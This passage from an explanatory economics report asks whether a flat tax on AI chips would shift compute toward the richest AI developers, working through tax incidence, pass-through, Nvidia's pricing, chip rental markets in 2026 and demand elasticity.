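# Whether a flat chip tax concentrates compute among the richest AI developers

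## What a flat chip tax is and who would pay it

A chip tax is a levy on AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself. Compute is the computing power that a developer or researcher gets from such chips, whether by owning them, renting them or paying to use a model that runs on someone else's. A flat chip tax charges every buyer of accelerators the same rate, whatever the buyer's purpose or size, from a university laboratory with eight GPUs to a company with 800,000.

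Critics doubt that a flat rate would affect all buyers equally. A company with tens of billions of dollars to spend may pay the tax and keep building, while smaller users (universities, startups, nonprofits and open-source groups) cut back. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would then have a larger share of the world's compute, and fewer outsiders could check those companies' work.

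### Where a government would collect it

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the taxpayer, who legally owes the tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. A tax's incidence describes who ends up poorer once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted. Under a chip tax, the taxpayer and the remitter would normally be the same company, either a chip maker or an importer. A university that never receives a tax bill might still bear part of the cost through higher prices for chips or cloud time.

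Governments usually collect excises, which are taxes on particular goods, early in the supply chain. This suits AI chips because so few companies sell them. Nvidia alone takes more than 90 per cent of AI chip revenue, according to *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), which the technology-policy director of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, gave to a House subcommittee in April. But a customs officer sees the importer and not the eventual user, and a single shipment of chips to Amazon may end up serving a frontier developer, a bank and a graduate student. The rate is flat partly because the government cannot yet tell large users from small ones at the point where it collects the tax.

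Factories abroad make about 90 per cent of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026), so the United States would collect most of a flat chip tax at the border. A tariff applies only to imports, but a flat chip tax would also apply to chips made in American factories, so it would not reward companies for moving production home.

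Imported chips are hard to tax because accelerators often arrive already soldered into other hardware. When the US government exempted some chips from its tariffs in 2025, an analyst who spoke to Fortune (2025) asked whether the exemption still applied once the chip was on a circuit board or in a server. A chip tax raises the same question. Importers will bring in finished servers if the tax covers only bare chips, while taxing everything with a chip inside means customs has to check the contents of every product. Some importers may also evade the tax by smuggling, which the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, expected to increase when the government set a charge on chip exports to China.

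A flat chip tax can be a percentage of the price (an ad valorem tax) or a fixed sum per chip. Suppose a top accelerator costs $30,000 and an older one costs $6,000. A 10 per cent tax adds $3,000 to the price of the top chip and $600 to that of the older one. A fixed tax of $3,000 also raises the price of the top chip by 10 per cent, but it raises the price of the older one by 50 per cent. If smaller users tend to use cheaper chips, a fixed tax raises their chip costs by a larger percentage than it does for larger users.

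A percentage tax needs a price, but Google does not buy TPUs from itself at a market price. Their declared value might be close to what the factory charged, which excludes the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay and would be taxed on. A buyer with a bulk discount would also owe less per chip than a small buyer of identical hardware. Faivre and Cen point out that large firms could similarly escape a tax on data-centre time by running their own data centres, and that a version covering internal use would make sense only as a charge per unit. Even at a flat rate, either tax can fall more heavily on smaller users before anyone changes their behaviour.

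### What chip taxes are for

Only two of the 34 options in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) are chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Ramzanali says data-centre operators and chip importers and exporters would pay them. Ten of the 34 fall on data centres and ten on AI companies and their products. The paper sorts the options, which cover local, state and federal governments, into six groups and recommends none over the rest. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, reviewed the field in the same month, October 2026.

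Most politicians have proposed taxing something other than chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the energy that data centres use, Senator Ron Wyden has drafted an excise on the centres themselves, and Representative Greg Casar wants a tax on tokens, the units of data a model processes, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also favour a token tax, which they define as a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. This would reach the customer directly, whereas a chip tax starts at the other end of the supply chain.

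People want to tax chips or compute to raise revenue, to slow AI down, or to serve trade policy. O'Neil (2025) proposes raising revenue from energy, chips or compute time, arguing that these are practical to tax because they are tangible. The economist Simon Johnson thinks a tax on compute is worth considering as a way to slow automation, a view the Cato Institute (2026) quotes and disagrees with. Trade policy produced the levies that governments have actually imposed, including the 25 per cent tariff that the US placed on certain AI chips in January 2026.

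Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax which sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. The objection that a flat chip tax concentrates compute among the richest developers is strongest against a tax high enough to change what people buy. A 2 per cent levy that pays for a regulator and a 100 per cent levy meant to halt an AI race are both flat chip taxes, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

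The loudest objections in 2026 are about harm to the economy and to AI development, not about who ends up with the chips. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that advocates overlook AI's economic benefits. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI development or send it elsewhere. Economists have a more precise objection. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* bases it on Diamond–Mirrlees production efficiency, the standard result that a government should avoid distorting production and instead redistribute from what the economy produces. Compute is used in drug discovery and weather forecasting much as steel is used in bridges, so taxing it makes every later product more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood's Brookings article *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI services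 that people consume and capital that produces other things.

All these objections would apply even if every user cut back by the same proportion, but the concentration argument depends on users cutting back unequally.

### How each kind of user gets compute

The companies that buy or design accelerators in bulk are at the top of the chain. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of more than $350 billion on AI data centres in 2025, according to *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, by the economist Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Three of the four are also the leading cloud providers, which own chips and rent out their use. Amazon has 28 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 and Google 14, according to Ramzanali's testimony. Smaller specialists known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave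 and Lambda, also rent out AI chips.

Frontier developers sit at different points on this chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains models. OpenAI and Anthropic have bought much of their capacity from cloud providers. They are renters, as startups are, but not on the same terms, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, Google has invested in Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both. Whether a developer buys or rents chips therefore does not depend simply on its size, and a chip tax would reach some of the richest developers indirectly, through the prices their cloud providers charge.

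Most startups rent chips from a cloud provider or don't use them directly. Ramzanali's testimony mentions dozens of companies, including Cursor and Perplexity, that build applications on models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The price these companies pay for model access includes the compute. A tax at the border would reach them only if the chip seller passed it on to the cloud provider, the cloud provider to the model developer, and the model developer to them. Any of these sellers might absorb some of it.

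*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes some university scientists who train or fine-tune large models, such as protein models, on commercial clouds, and others who use GPU clusters run by their institutions. According to the report, commercial clouds suit fundamental research poorly because providers build for the security and reliability that online commerce demands, so researchers pay for standards they do not need. Some institutions have committed to cheaper computing tailored to research and others have not, so the gap between universities is already wide. The report also recommends including compute allocations in research grants and suggests possibly expanding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. A university that buys its own cluster would pay a chip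 tax at purchase, much as Amazon would, but from a fixed grant.

Open-source groups also mostly rent their compute. They need far less of it to adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, than to train a model from scratch.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration means how much of the total compute the largest holders control. The simplest measure is their combined share: add up the percentages held by the top two, or three, or five. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) uses everybody's share and gives extra weight to big ones. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares,

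HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

and it runs from near zero, when a great many holders each have a sliver, to 10,000, when one holder has everything.

Suppose three firms have 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips. Their shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and the top two hold 80 per cent. After a tax, they cut back to 48,000, 26,000 and 16,000 chips. The largest firm has fewer chips than before, but its share of the smaller total has risen to 53.3 per cent. The top two now hold 82.2 per cent, and the HHI is about 3,995. If each firm had cut by a tenth instead, the shares and the HHI would not have changed. Concentration depends on how the firms' proportional cuts differ, so the tax could shrink total compute a great deal without concentrating it.

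The two measures can give different results. The top two have 80 per cent whether the shares are 40, 40 and 20 or 60, 20 and 20, but the HHI is 3,600 in the first case and 4,400 in the second.

Both measures also depend on whether rented chips are counted under their owner or under whoever runs programs on them. If they are counted by owner, the figures describe the cloud business, where the three leaders hold 63 per cent of the market. The argument about a chip tax concerns AI developers, whom the figures describe only if chips are counted by user. Investments that tie cloud providers to developers make even the line between owner and user less clear.

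Neither measure detects harm to very small users well. Suppose a thousand research groups each hold a thousandth of one per cent of the world's compute. Together they hold 1 per cent and contribute a thousandth of a point to the HHI. If they all stopped using compute, the index would rise by about 2 per cent.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, the case against a flat chip tax runs as follows.

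1. The tax raises the price that users of compute pay.
2. Smaller users cut their use by a larger percentage than frontier developers do.
3. The largest developers' share of compute therefore rises.
4. That rise is harmful.
5. Independent safety research, meaning research on the risks and control of AI done outside the companies that build the models, shrinks.

If smaller developers cut their compute by a larger proportion than the richest developers do, the richest developers' share necessarily rises, so the dispute is about how much. The loss of safety research does not depend on market shares. A tax that halved the compute of a hundred small research groups would damage their work even if the HHI barely changed.

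Luck's piece for CSIS comes closest to making the whole argument, though it is about a tariff and doesn't mention universities or safety research. Responding to President Trump's 2025 proposal of a 100 per cent tariff on semiconductors, Luck argued that cash-rich companies might absorb the cost for a while, whereas small labs and startups with budgets under $10 million a year would lose access to frontier compute entirely. Luck said this would create "a dangerous concentration dynamic" that stifles innovation. But a lab with that budget was not at the frontier before any tariff, since the four largest buyers planned to spend some 35,000 times that amount in 2025. It is more plausible that such a lab could lose a good part of the little compute it had, though this is a more modest claim.

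Other sources address only parts of the question. In Fortune's 2025 report, analysts disagreed about how higher costs would affect the richest companies. One expected a cost increase of up to 30 per cent to dampen investment, while another thought data centres were too critical to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for that to happen. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that access to compute is self-reinforcing, because better models attract customers whose money pays for the next round of infrastructure. It adds that research groups without such access can still study small models and efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. The paper does not discuss taxes, and its concern is with independent scrutiny in general, not only safety research.

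Faivre and Cen warn that powerful firms may shape an AI tax so that its costs fall on smaller deployers. They also see an advantage in taxes because small firms already know how to file them, while many other AI rules require a compliance team. A startup that can easily file a tax may still be unable to afford it, however. Some advocates expect AI taxes to spread power out. Lucas Irwin made that case for token taxes in an October 2026 talk, INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, and Ramzanali's survey lists checking power among the uses of taxes. But a token tax grows with sales of model use, whereas a chip tax falls on anyone who needs chips, including those with nothing to sell.

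The price rise in the first premise is what writers most often take for granted. CSIS estimated that a 100 per cent tariff would raise the price of AI servers by 50 to 75 per cent. Chips account for more than half of a server's cost, so CSIS in effect assumed that buyers would bear the whole tariff and chip sellers none of it.

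## How much of the tax reaches buyers and renters of chips

Pass-through is the share of a tax that shows up as a higher price for the user, and CSIS assumed it was 100 per cent. For AI chips the true figure could be far lower, because Nvidia has very large margins and could accept smaller ones. It could also differ between a university that buys its own cluster and a startup that rents by the hour.

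### When sellers compete

Suppose many firms sell identical chips and none of them can set the price. Buyers pay p for a chip, and after a tax of t the seller keeps p − t. The price settles where the number of chips that buyers want, D, equals the number that sellers offer, S:

D(p) = S(p − t)

Now raise the tax slightly, by dt. The buyer's price moves by dp and the seller's by dp − dt. Demand and supply still have to match, so they change by the same amount:

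D′ dp = S′ (dp − dt), and therefore dp/dt = S′ / (S′ − D′)

D′ and S′ are the slopes of the demand and supply curves, and D′ is negative because buyers want fewer chips at a higher price. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by price over quantity turns the slopes into elasticities:

pass-through = s / (s + d)

When the price rises by 1 per cent, output rises by s per cent and use falls by d per cent, where d is the price elasticity of demand. Whichever side finds it harder to adjust pays more of the tax.

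ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) cites a study that found an elasticity of 1.3 for information technology in general. If d is 1.3, pass-through is 43 per cent when s is 1, 79 per cent when s is 5 and 94 per cent when s is 20. ITIF does not calculate pass-through and treats a chip tariff as a price rise for users, which is roughly right only if s is large.

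The size of s depends on how long chip makers have to respond. Albrecht, who objects that a compute tax makes later products more expensive, assumes elastic supply. That is reasonable over ten years, since companies can build more or fewer factories, but not over one year. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a single firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need, and that three firms make essentially all of their high-bandwidth memory.

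Output of AI chips is still growing quickly. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to an industry newsletter (Parekh 2026). But manufacturers plan that growth well ahead, so a tax can do little to change how many chips leave the factory three months after it starts.

### When the seller sets the price

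The formula assumes sellers who take the market price as given, but Nvidia is dominant enough to set its own prices. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so each dollar of sales cost it about 25 cents to produce. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter, prices a B200, one of Nvidia's leading chips, at $40,000 in late 2025. At Nvidia's average margin, the chip would cost about $10,000 to make.

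If a chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and the tax is 25 per cent of Nvidia's price, a buyer who pays p in total leaves Nvidia a profit of p/1.25 − 10,000, which equals (p − 12,500)/1.25. Dividing by 1.25 doesn't change which price is most profitable, so Nvidia would set p as if there were no tax and the chip cost $12,500 to make. Even if the tax comes to $10,000 a chip, it therefore affects Nvidia's pricing like a $2,500 rise in production cost.

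How much of the $2,500 tax reaches the buyer depends on the shape of the demand curve. If demand is a straight line, a monopolist passes on half of any rise in cost, so the buyer pays $41,250, about 3 per cent more than before, and Nvidia keeps $33,000 instead of $40,000. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, a monopolist charges a fixed multiple of its cost, here four, so the buyer pays $50,000 and bears the entire tax. Both curves fit the same starting price and cost, so we cannot tell from Nvidia's accounts which is closer to the truth.

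A fixed tax per chip stays the same when Nvidia raises its price, so it gives Nvidia less reason to hold the price down than a percentage tax does. With straight-line demand, a fixed tax of $10,000 a chip adds $5,000 to what the buyer pays. The percentage tax in the same example collects $8,250 a chip and adds $1,250. This is one reason for a government worried about smaller users to prefer a percentage tax.

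Nvidia could afford to absorb the tax. If it cut its price to $32,000 so that the buyer still paid $40,000 with tax, its gross margin would fall to about 69 per cent. But companies that can absorb a cost don't always do so, and the arithmetic above assumes a seller that already charges the most profitable price.

### Fixed supply, and chips sold below what buyers would pay

Over a few months the number of chips is close to fixed, so s in the competitive formula is close to zero, and so is pass-through. Suppose the number is completely fixed and buyers want exactly that many chips at $60,000 each. If sellers kept charging $60,000 after a 25 per cent tax, the total price to buyers would be $75,000 and some chips would go unsold. Sellers therefore have to cut their price to $48,000, which brings the buyer's total back to $60,000. The same buyers get the same chips, so the tax raises money from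 sellers without changing anyone's share of compute, however much richer some buyers are than others.

This argument fails if the seller was charging less than the market would bear. Suppose that Nvidia asks $40,000 for those chips, although it could sell them all at $60,000, and chooses who gets them. After the tax, it can keep its own price the same. Buyers then pay $50,000, and Nvidia still sells every chip because demand still exceeds supply. Pass-through is 100 per cent and total sales are unchanged, but a laboratory that could pay at most $45,000 drops out, and its chips go to a buyer further down the queue. This concentrates compute more than an ordinary fall in sales would, because each chip that a smaller user gives up goes to a buyer with more money.

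Nvidia might still cut its price, though it would be under no pressure to. A company that charges less than it could, perhaps to keep its customers' goodwill, might absorb part of a tax for the same reason.

### Chip prices and rents in late 2026

The evidence for most of 2026 is consistent with chips being priced below what buyers would pay. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, which surveys cloud providers and their customers about rents, compared looking for a cluster to rent with trying to buy drugs. The rent for a B200 fell from about $3.20 an hour to $2.80 during 2025, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. By early December 2026 it was $8.92, up from $6.38 three months before, according to data from Ornn, which tracks rental deals, cited in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) on CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site. The same report says that a cloud provider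 recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. Few buyers would refuse to pay more for a machine that repays them in nine months and runs for years, unless they expected rents to collapse.

Nvidia's margin also suggests that the gains from scarcity went to companies that already had chips to let. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48 per cent from late August, yet Nvidia's gross margin slipped from 75.0 to 74.8 per cent between its second and third quarters. If Nvidia had raised its prices in step with rents, its margin should have jumped. Rising costs may partly explain why it didn't, since memory prices climbed through the year, according to Temple 8. Nvidia expects a margin of only 71 to 72 per cent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

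During the shortage, a chip tax would have raised purchase prices but hardly affected rents. SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to other companies, was charging smaller customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for chips of the B200's generation until late November, by Parekh's account, while Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. Smaller renters were already paying as much as the shortage allowed providers to charge. A tax on new chips could have raised that price only by reducing the number of chips in use, and it would hardly have done so. Even if a cloud provider bore the whole of a 25 per cent tax, it would have recovered its money in about eleven months instead of nine, and it would still have bought every chip it could get. The tax would therefore have come largely out of cloud providers' profits, but a university buying its own cluster would have paid the extra $10,000 a chip itself.

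The shortage may now be ending. SpaceX cut its price for smaller customers to between $10 and $12, which changed their costs more than a 25 per cent chip tax plausibly could. Anthropic is giving up a cluster of about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX is offering at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. Ornn's index for the newer B300 has fallen 24 per cent since mid-October. On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. A few days later The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups had over-committed and were quietly looking for others to rent their servers. CFi.CN, however, finds rents stable overall and attributes the dip to a one-off regulatory change, a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips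 in South-East Asian data centres and so frees those chips for other renters.

If supply runs ahead of demand, sellers will bear more of a new tax at first. Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Because it has promised to buy so much from its suppliers, Nvidia cannot easily make fewer chips and would probably cut prices before letting unsold chips pile up. Later, the tax will reach renters, because cloud providers will buy new chips only if rents cover their cost, including the tax.

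### From the chip to the rent

The tax raises rental prices by a smaller percentage than it raises chip prices, because rental prices also cover other costs. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* separates computing hardware from the power, cooling and buildings that a data centre also needs, and a tax on accelerators doesn't directly raise the cost of those. As a rule of thumb, the percentage rise in a rental price is the tax rate, times the share of the tax that the chip maker passes on, times the share of chips in the cost of the rental.

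Suppose that Nvidia passes on the whole $10,000 tax, and that a cloud provider keeps the chip for four years and rents it out 80 per cent of the time. The tax then adds 36 cents to the cost of each of the roughly 28,000 rented hours, before interest. That is 13 per cent of the 2025 rent of $2.80 and 4 per cent of the December 2026 rent of $8.92. If the provider expected to earn its money back in three years, the tax would add 48 cents an hour. These increases would matter to a startup that spends most of its money on compute, but they are well below the 25 per cent tax rate.

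Albrecht argues instead that a tax on inputs compounds along the supply chain, citing a 10 per cent tariff on car parts that becomes an effective tax of 30 per cent on the finished car. That can happen when parts cross a border several times and are taxed each time, or when the tax is measured against the value the assembler adds rather than the car's price. It does not happen when a government taxes each chip once. If every company in the chain adds a fixed percentage markup, the tax passed on grows in dollars at each step, but so does the price, and the final buyer never faces a larger percentage than the original rate. A chip tax could compound if customs taxed a chip on arrival and then taxed the full value of a server containing it, so the law would have to rule that out.

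Akimitsu uses the cost-share principle to show that more expensive gallium or packaging would barely raise the price of an AI system, since these inputs are a tiny part of its cost. Chips make up a larger share of a data centre's cost, so a chip tax would raise that cost noticeably, though by a smaller percentage than it raises the price of chips.

People who buy access to a model, instead of chips or chip time, are one step further from the tax. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes chip rents rising through 2026 while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove down token prices. According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent over the same months in which B200 rents rose 48 per cent. In a period like that, a startup built on somebody else's model might not notice a chip tax. The effect may only be delayed,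 though, because a developer that sells below cost must eventually raise its prices or find another way to cover the loss.

### The CCIA model

CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a lobby for technology companies. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) follows a tax from imported hardware to the cost of a whole data centre. It supposes that the US government ends the exemption for data centres in its January 2026 chip tariff and charges 25 per cent on both chips and the servers that contain them. The calculation has three parts:

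- Computing equipment makes up 78 per cent of data-centre spending (servers 61 per cent, networking 10 and storage 6.5).
- The United States imports 80 per cent of that equipment, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70 to 90 per cent.
- The tariff rate is 25 per cent.

Multiplying the three figures gives 15.6 per cent, which CCIA describes as a tax on data-centre construction. At a 10 per cent rate, the result is 6.2 per cent. If servers were exempt from the 25 per cent tariff, it would be about 4.7 per cent.

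CCIA then assumes that 10 per cent of building by the largest cloud companies would stop, move abroad or be delayed past 2030, along with 40 per cent for developers that build with borrowed money and 20 per cent for the rest. The average is about 20 per cent, or $450 billion of investment over five years. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an update from October, applies the same 15.6 per cent to a larger building programme, with $900 billion at risk between 2027 and 2031.

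The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* notes that CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff, and calls the estimate "an advocacy document with a methodology attached". It says the estimate depends most on the assumed 80 per cent import share, which it finds defensible.

The assumption about pass-through looks weaker. CCIA expects pass-through to approach 100 per cent "given the highly consolidated supply chain and lack of domestic alternatives". The lack of alternatives stops buyers from avoiding the tax by shopping elsewhere. But in a consolidated supply chain a few companies earn large margins, and as the straight-line example shows, such a company may profit most by absorbing most of a percentage tax. The October update adds that compute inputs are in short supply. If supply cannot expand, a tax falls on sellers, unless they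 were charging less than the market would bear. CCIA could use the 2026 evidence to argue that they were, but neither of its arguments depends on that claim. If sellers absorbed half of the tariff, the 15.6 per cent figure would fall to 7.8 per cent.

A flat chip tax would also have a different base. It would not be limited to imports, so the 80 per cent import share would drop out of the calculation, and a 25 per cent tax on all computing equipment would come to 19.5 per cent of construction costs. The figure would be far smaller if the government taxed only the accelerators inside the servers. Servers are 61 per cent of spending, and CSIS estimates that chips are more than half of a server's cost. If they are exactly half, a 25 per cent tax with full pass-through would add 7.6 per cent to the cost of a data centre, and proportionately more if their share is higher.

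### How an equal rate can favour large firms

The same tax rate would not raise prices equally for everyone. A flat tax could therefore favour large firms in four ways, even if smaller users responded no more strongly than large ones to the same price rise.

**Chips already in use.** A tax on new chips does not apply to chips bought before it began. If new chips rise in price, old chips that do the same work rise in value by as much. Temple 8 makes this point about rising memory costs, arguing that a B200 bought in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later than it did to buy. The rise in value from a tax would greatly benefit a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but not a startup that had yet to buy any. Companies with cash and a good place in Nvidia's queue could also stock up before the tax took effect.

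Anyone who already owns chips has this advantage, whatever their size, so a university with a three-year-old cluster has it over a well-funded newcomer. The advantage depends on the tax raising the price of new chips, so there is none if Nvidia absorbs the tax. It also fades quickly while the industry is growing this fast. On the JPMorgan estimates, a worldwide tax starting in January 2027 would exempt the 26.4 million chips shipped in the previous two years but cover 23.3 million in its first year. A government could remove the advantage altogether by charging a yearly tax on chips in use, but it would need to know who had them.

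**Chips made in-house.** A percentage tax favours companies that make their own chips, because in-house chips have a lower declared value. At 25 per cent, a chip bought for $40,000 bears $10,000 of tax, while a comparable chip made in-house for $10,000 bears $2,500. The tax therefore raises the saving from making a chip in-house from $30,000 to $37,500. Only companies that need very large numbers of chips can spread the cost of designing them, so the tax gives the largest developers one more reason to leave Nvidia. Google did so long ago, and The Information mentions talks about where to install OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño.

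Both chips cost 25 per cent more than before, so the bought one is still four times as expensive. The advantage can even reverse if Nvidia absorbs most of the tax, as in the straight-line example, because its customers then pay $1,250 more per chip while the company that makes its own pays the full $2,500. Tax authorities could also value in-house chips at the price of a similar chip, as they already try to do for goods that move between branches of a multinational, but that invites long disputes about which chips are similar. A charge per chip requires no valuation but causes a different problem.

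A fixed tax takes a larger share of the price of a cheap chip. A tax of $2,500 is about 6 per cent of the price of a $40,000 chip and 25 per cent of the price of a $10,000 chip. Cheaper chips usually do less work too, so the gap is just as wide per unit of output. In Temple 8, a B200 produces about 12,300 tokens a second and the older H100 about 3,000, so a fixed tax costs an H100 buyer about four times as much for the same capacity.

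The usual answer is to exempt chips below a certain computing speed. This protects a laboratory that uses modest hardware, but not one that needs a few top chips. Manufacturers would have a reason to design chips just below the threshold, and large buyers could build big clusters from them tax-free. The threshold would also need regular revision, because one year's leading chip is a cheap chip a few years later. Taxing computing capacity instead of the number of chips would address both cheap chips and in-house chips. The tax on an H100 would be about a quarter of the tax on a B200, and the tax on a Google TPU would be the same as on an Nvidia chip of equal speed. The difficulty would be agreeing on a measure of speed that manufacturers could not game.

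A chip tax that raises the price of a chip also raises the expense the buyer can deduct from its profits. American companies can currently deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, and the federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so a profitable company that pays an extra $10,000 for a chip gets $2,100 of it back almost at once. A company without profits has to carry the deduction forward. If it waits five years and could have earned 10 per cent a year on the money, the $2,100 is worth about $1,300 to it today, and if it fails before making a profit, it gets nothing. The deduction doesn't help universities and charities, which generally pay no tax on income from their main work.

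Large AI developers are not necessarily profitable. Phillips describes the economics of building AI as "underwater", with sustained profits unlikely any time soon, so some frontier developers may be no better able to use the deduction than a startup. The deduction would most clearly benefit companies such as Google and Microsoft, which earn profits from their other businesses. A startup that rents chips may also benefit indirectly, because its cloud provider takes the deduction and competition may push the provider to pass part of it on through lower rents. Congress could treat profitable and loss-making companies alike by making the chip tax non-deductible, or by paying loss-making companies the value of the deduction in cash. A rule against deducting the tax would be simple to write for a company that pays the tax itself, but harder to enforce for a buyer whose supplier has included the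 tax in the price of a server.

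## Whether smaller users would cut back more than frontier developers

A user with a fixed compute budget gets 20 per cent less compute when the price rises by 25 per cent. With $100,000, for example, a laboratory can rent 25,000 hours at $4 an hour but only 20,000 at $5. If most smaller users have fixed budgets, the tax would concentrate compute among frontier developers only if those developers cut back by less than 20 per cent after the same price rise.

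With q for the quantity and p for the price, the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in use for each 1 per cent rise in price) is

ε = −(dq/q) / (dp/p)

A user who always spends the same sum B buys q = B/p. A small percentage rise in p then cuts q by the same percentage, so ε is exactly 1. The percentages match only for small changes, so a 25 per cent rise in price cuts this user's use by 20 per cent. More generally, if the elasticity stays constant, a 25 per cent rise multiplies use by 1.25 to the power −ε, which is a cut of 11 per cent when ε is 0.5 and 36 per cent when ε is 2.

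*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) sets out, for AI computing, that users spend more after a price rise if their elasticity is below 1 and less if it is above 1. A university group with a fixed allocation cannot spend more, so its elasticity cannot be below 1. The premise that smaller users would cut back more than frontier developers therefore depends on whether frontier developers would spend more on compute when its price rises.

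Few renters would see their rents rise by as much as 25 per cent. If a 25 per cent chip tax adds 4 to 13 per cent to rents, as estimated earlier, a renter with a fixed budget would lose 4 to 12 per cent of its compute. A university that buys its own chips could lose as much as 20 per cent.

### Why frontier developers might keep buying

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the first half of the year, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). If compute had cost 25 per cent more, the extra $2.2 billion would have exceeded Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion.

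Anthropic could still have paid. A summary of findings by the research group Epoch AI, *Our latest work* (2026), puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a 25 per cent surcharge would come to about $10 billion a year, which Anthropic's cash would cover for some twelve years if its use of compute stopped growing. Few startups could cover the same surcharge on their own compute for that long.

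Frontier developers can also spend well beyond their revenue while investors are willing to fund them. According to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Access to capital makes an elasticity below 1 possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a developer with plenty of cash may still decide that some training runs are not worth the higher price.

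Long contracts are a better reason to expect little response at first. Tully counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the prospectus, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts the total commitments nearer $800 billion. If these contracts fix the price, the cloud provider pays a new tax on the chips it has yet to install, unless they let it pass the tax on to Anthropic. Either way, Anthropic has already promised to pay for the capacity, so it has strong reason to use it.

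Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers have made no such promise, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If higher prices drove them away, Anthropic would keep its compute for a while but become more careful about signing the next contract. Smaller companies can also be stuck with compute they have committed to, like the startups trying to sublet their servers. Anthropic has also begun to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies run for it, so it would pay more of a chip tax directly than if it only rented.

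Frontier developers may also well pay whatever they must for compute because they fear falling behind. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

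But a race alone does not push a developer's elasticity below 1. Suppose developers compete for a prize of fixed value, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total compute. A tax that raises the price of compute by 25 per cent for all of them does not change the value of the prize or the odds that a given sum buys, so each developer does best by spending the same amount as before. It then gets 20 per cent less compute, just as the university with a fixed budget does. Developers would cut back less than this if they needed a minimum amount of compute to stay in the race. In an evenly matched race, they would cut back slightly more if some of their rivals were abroad and escaped the tax, because the same money would then buy them worse odds.

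### The Marshall–Hicks rules

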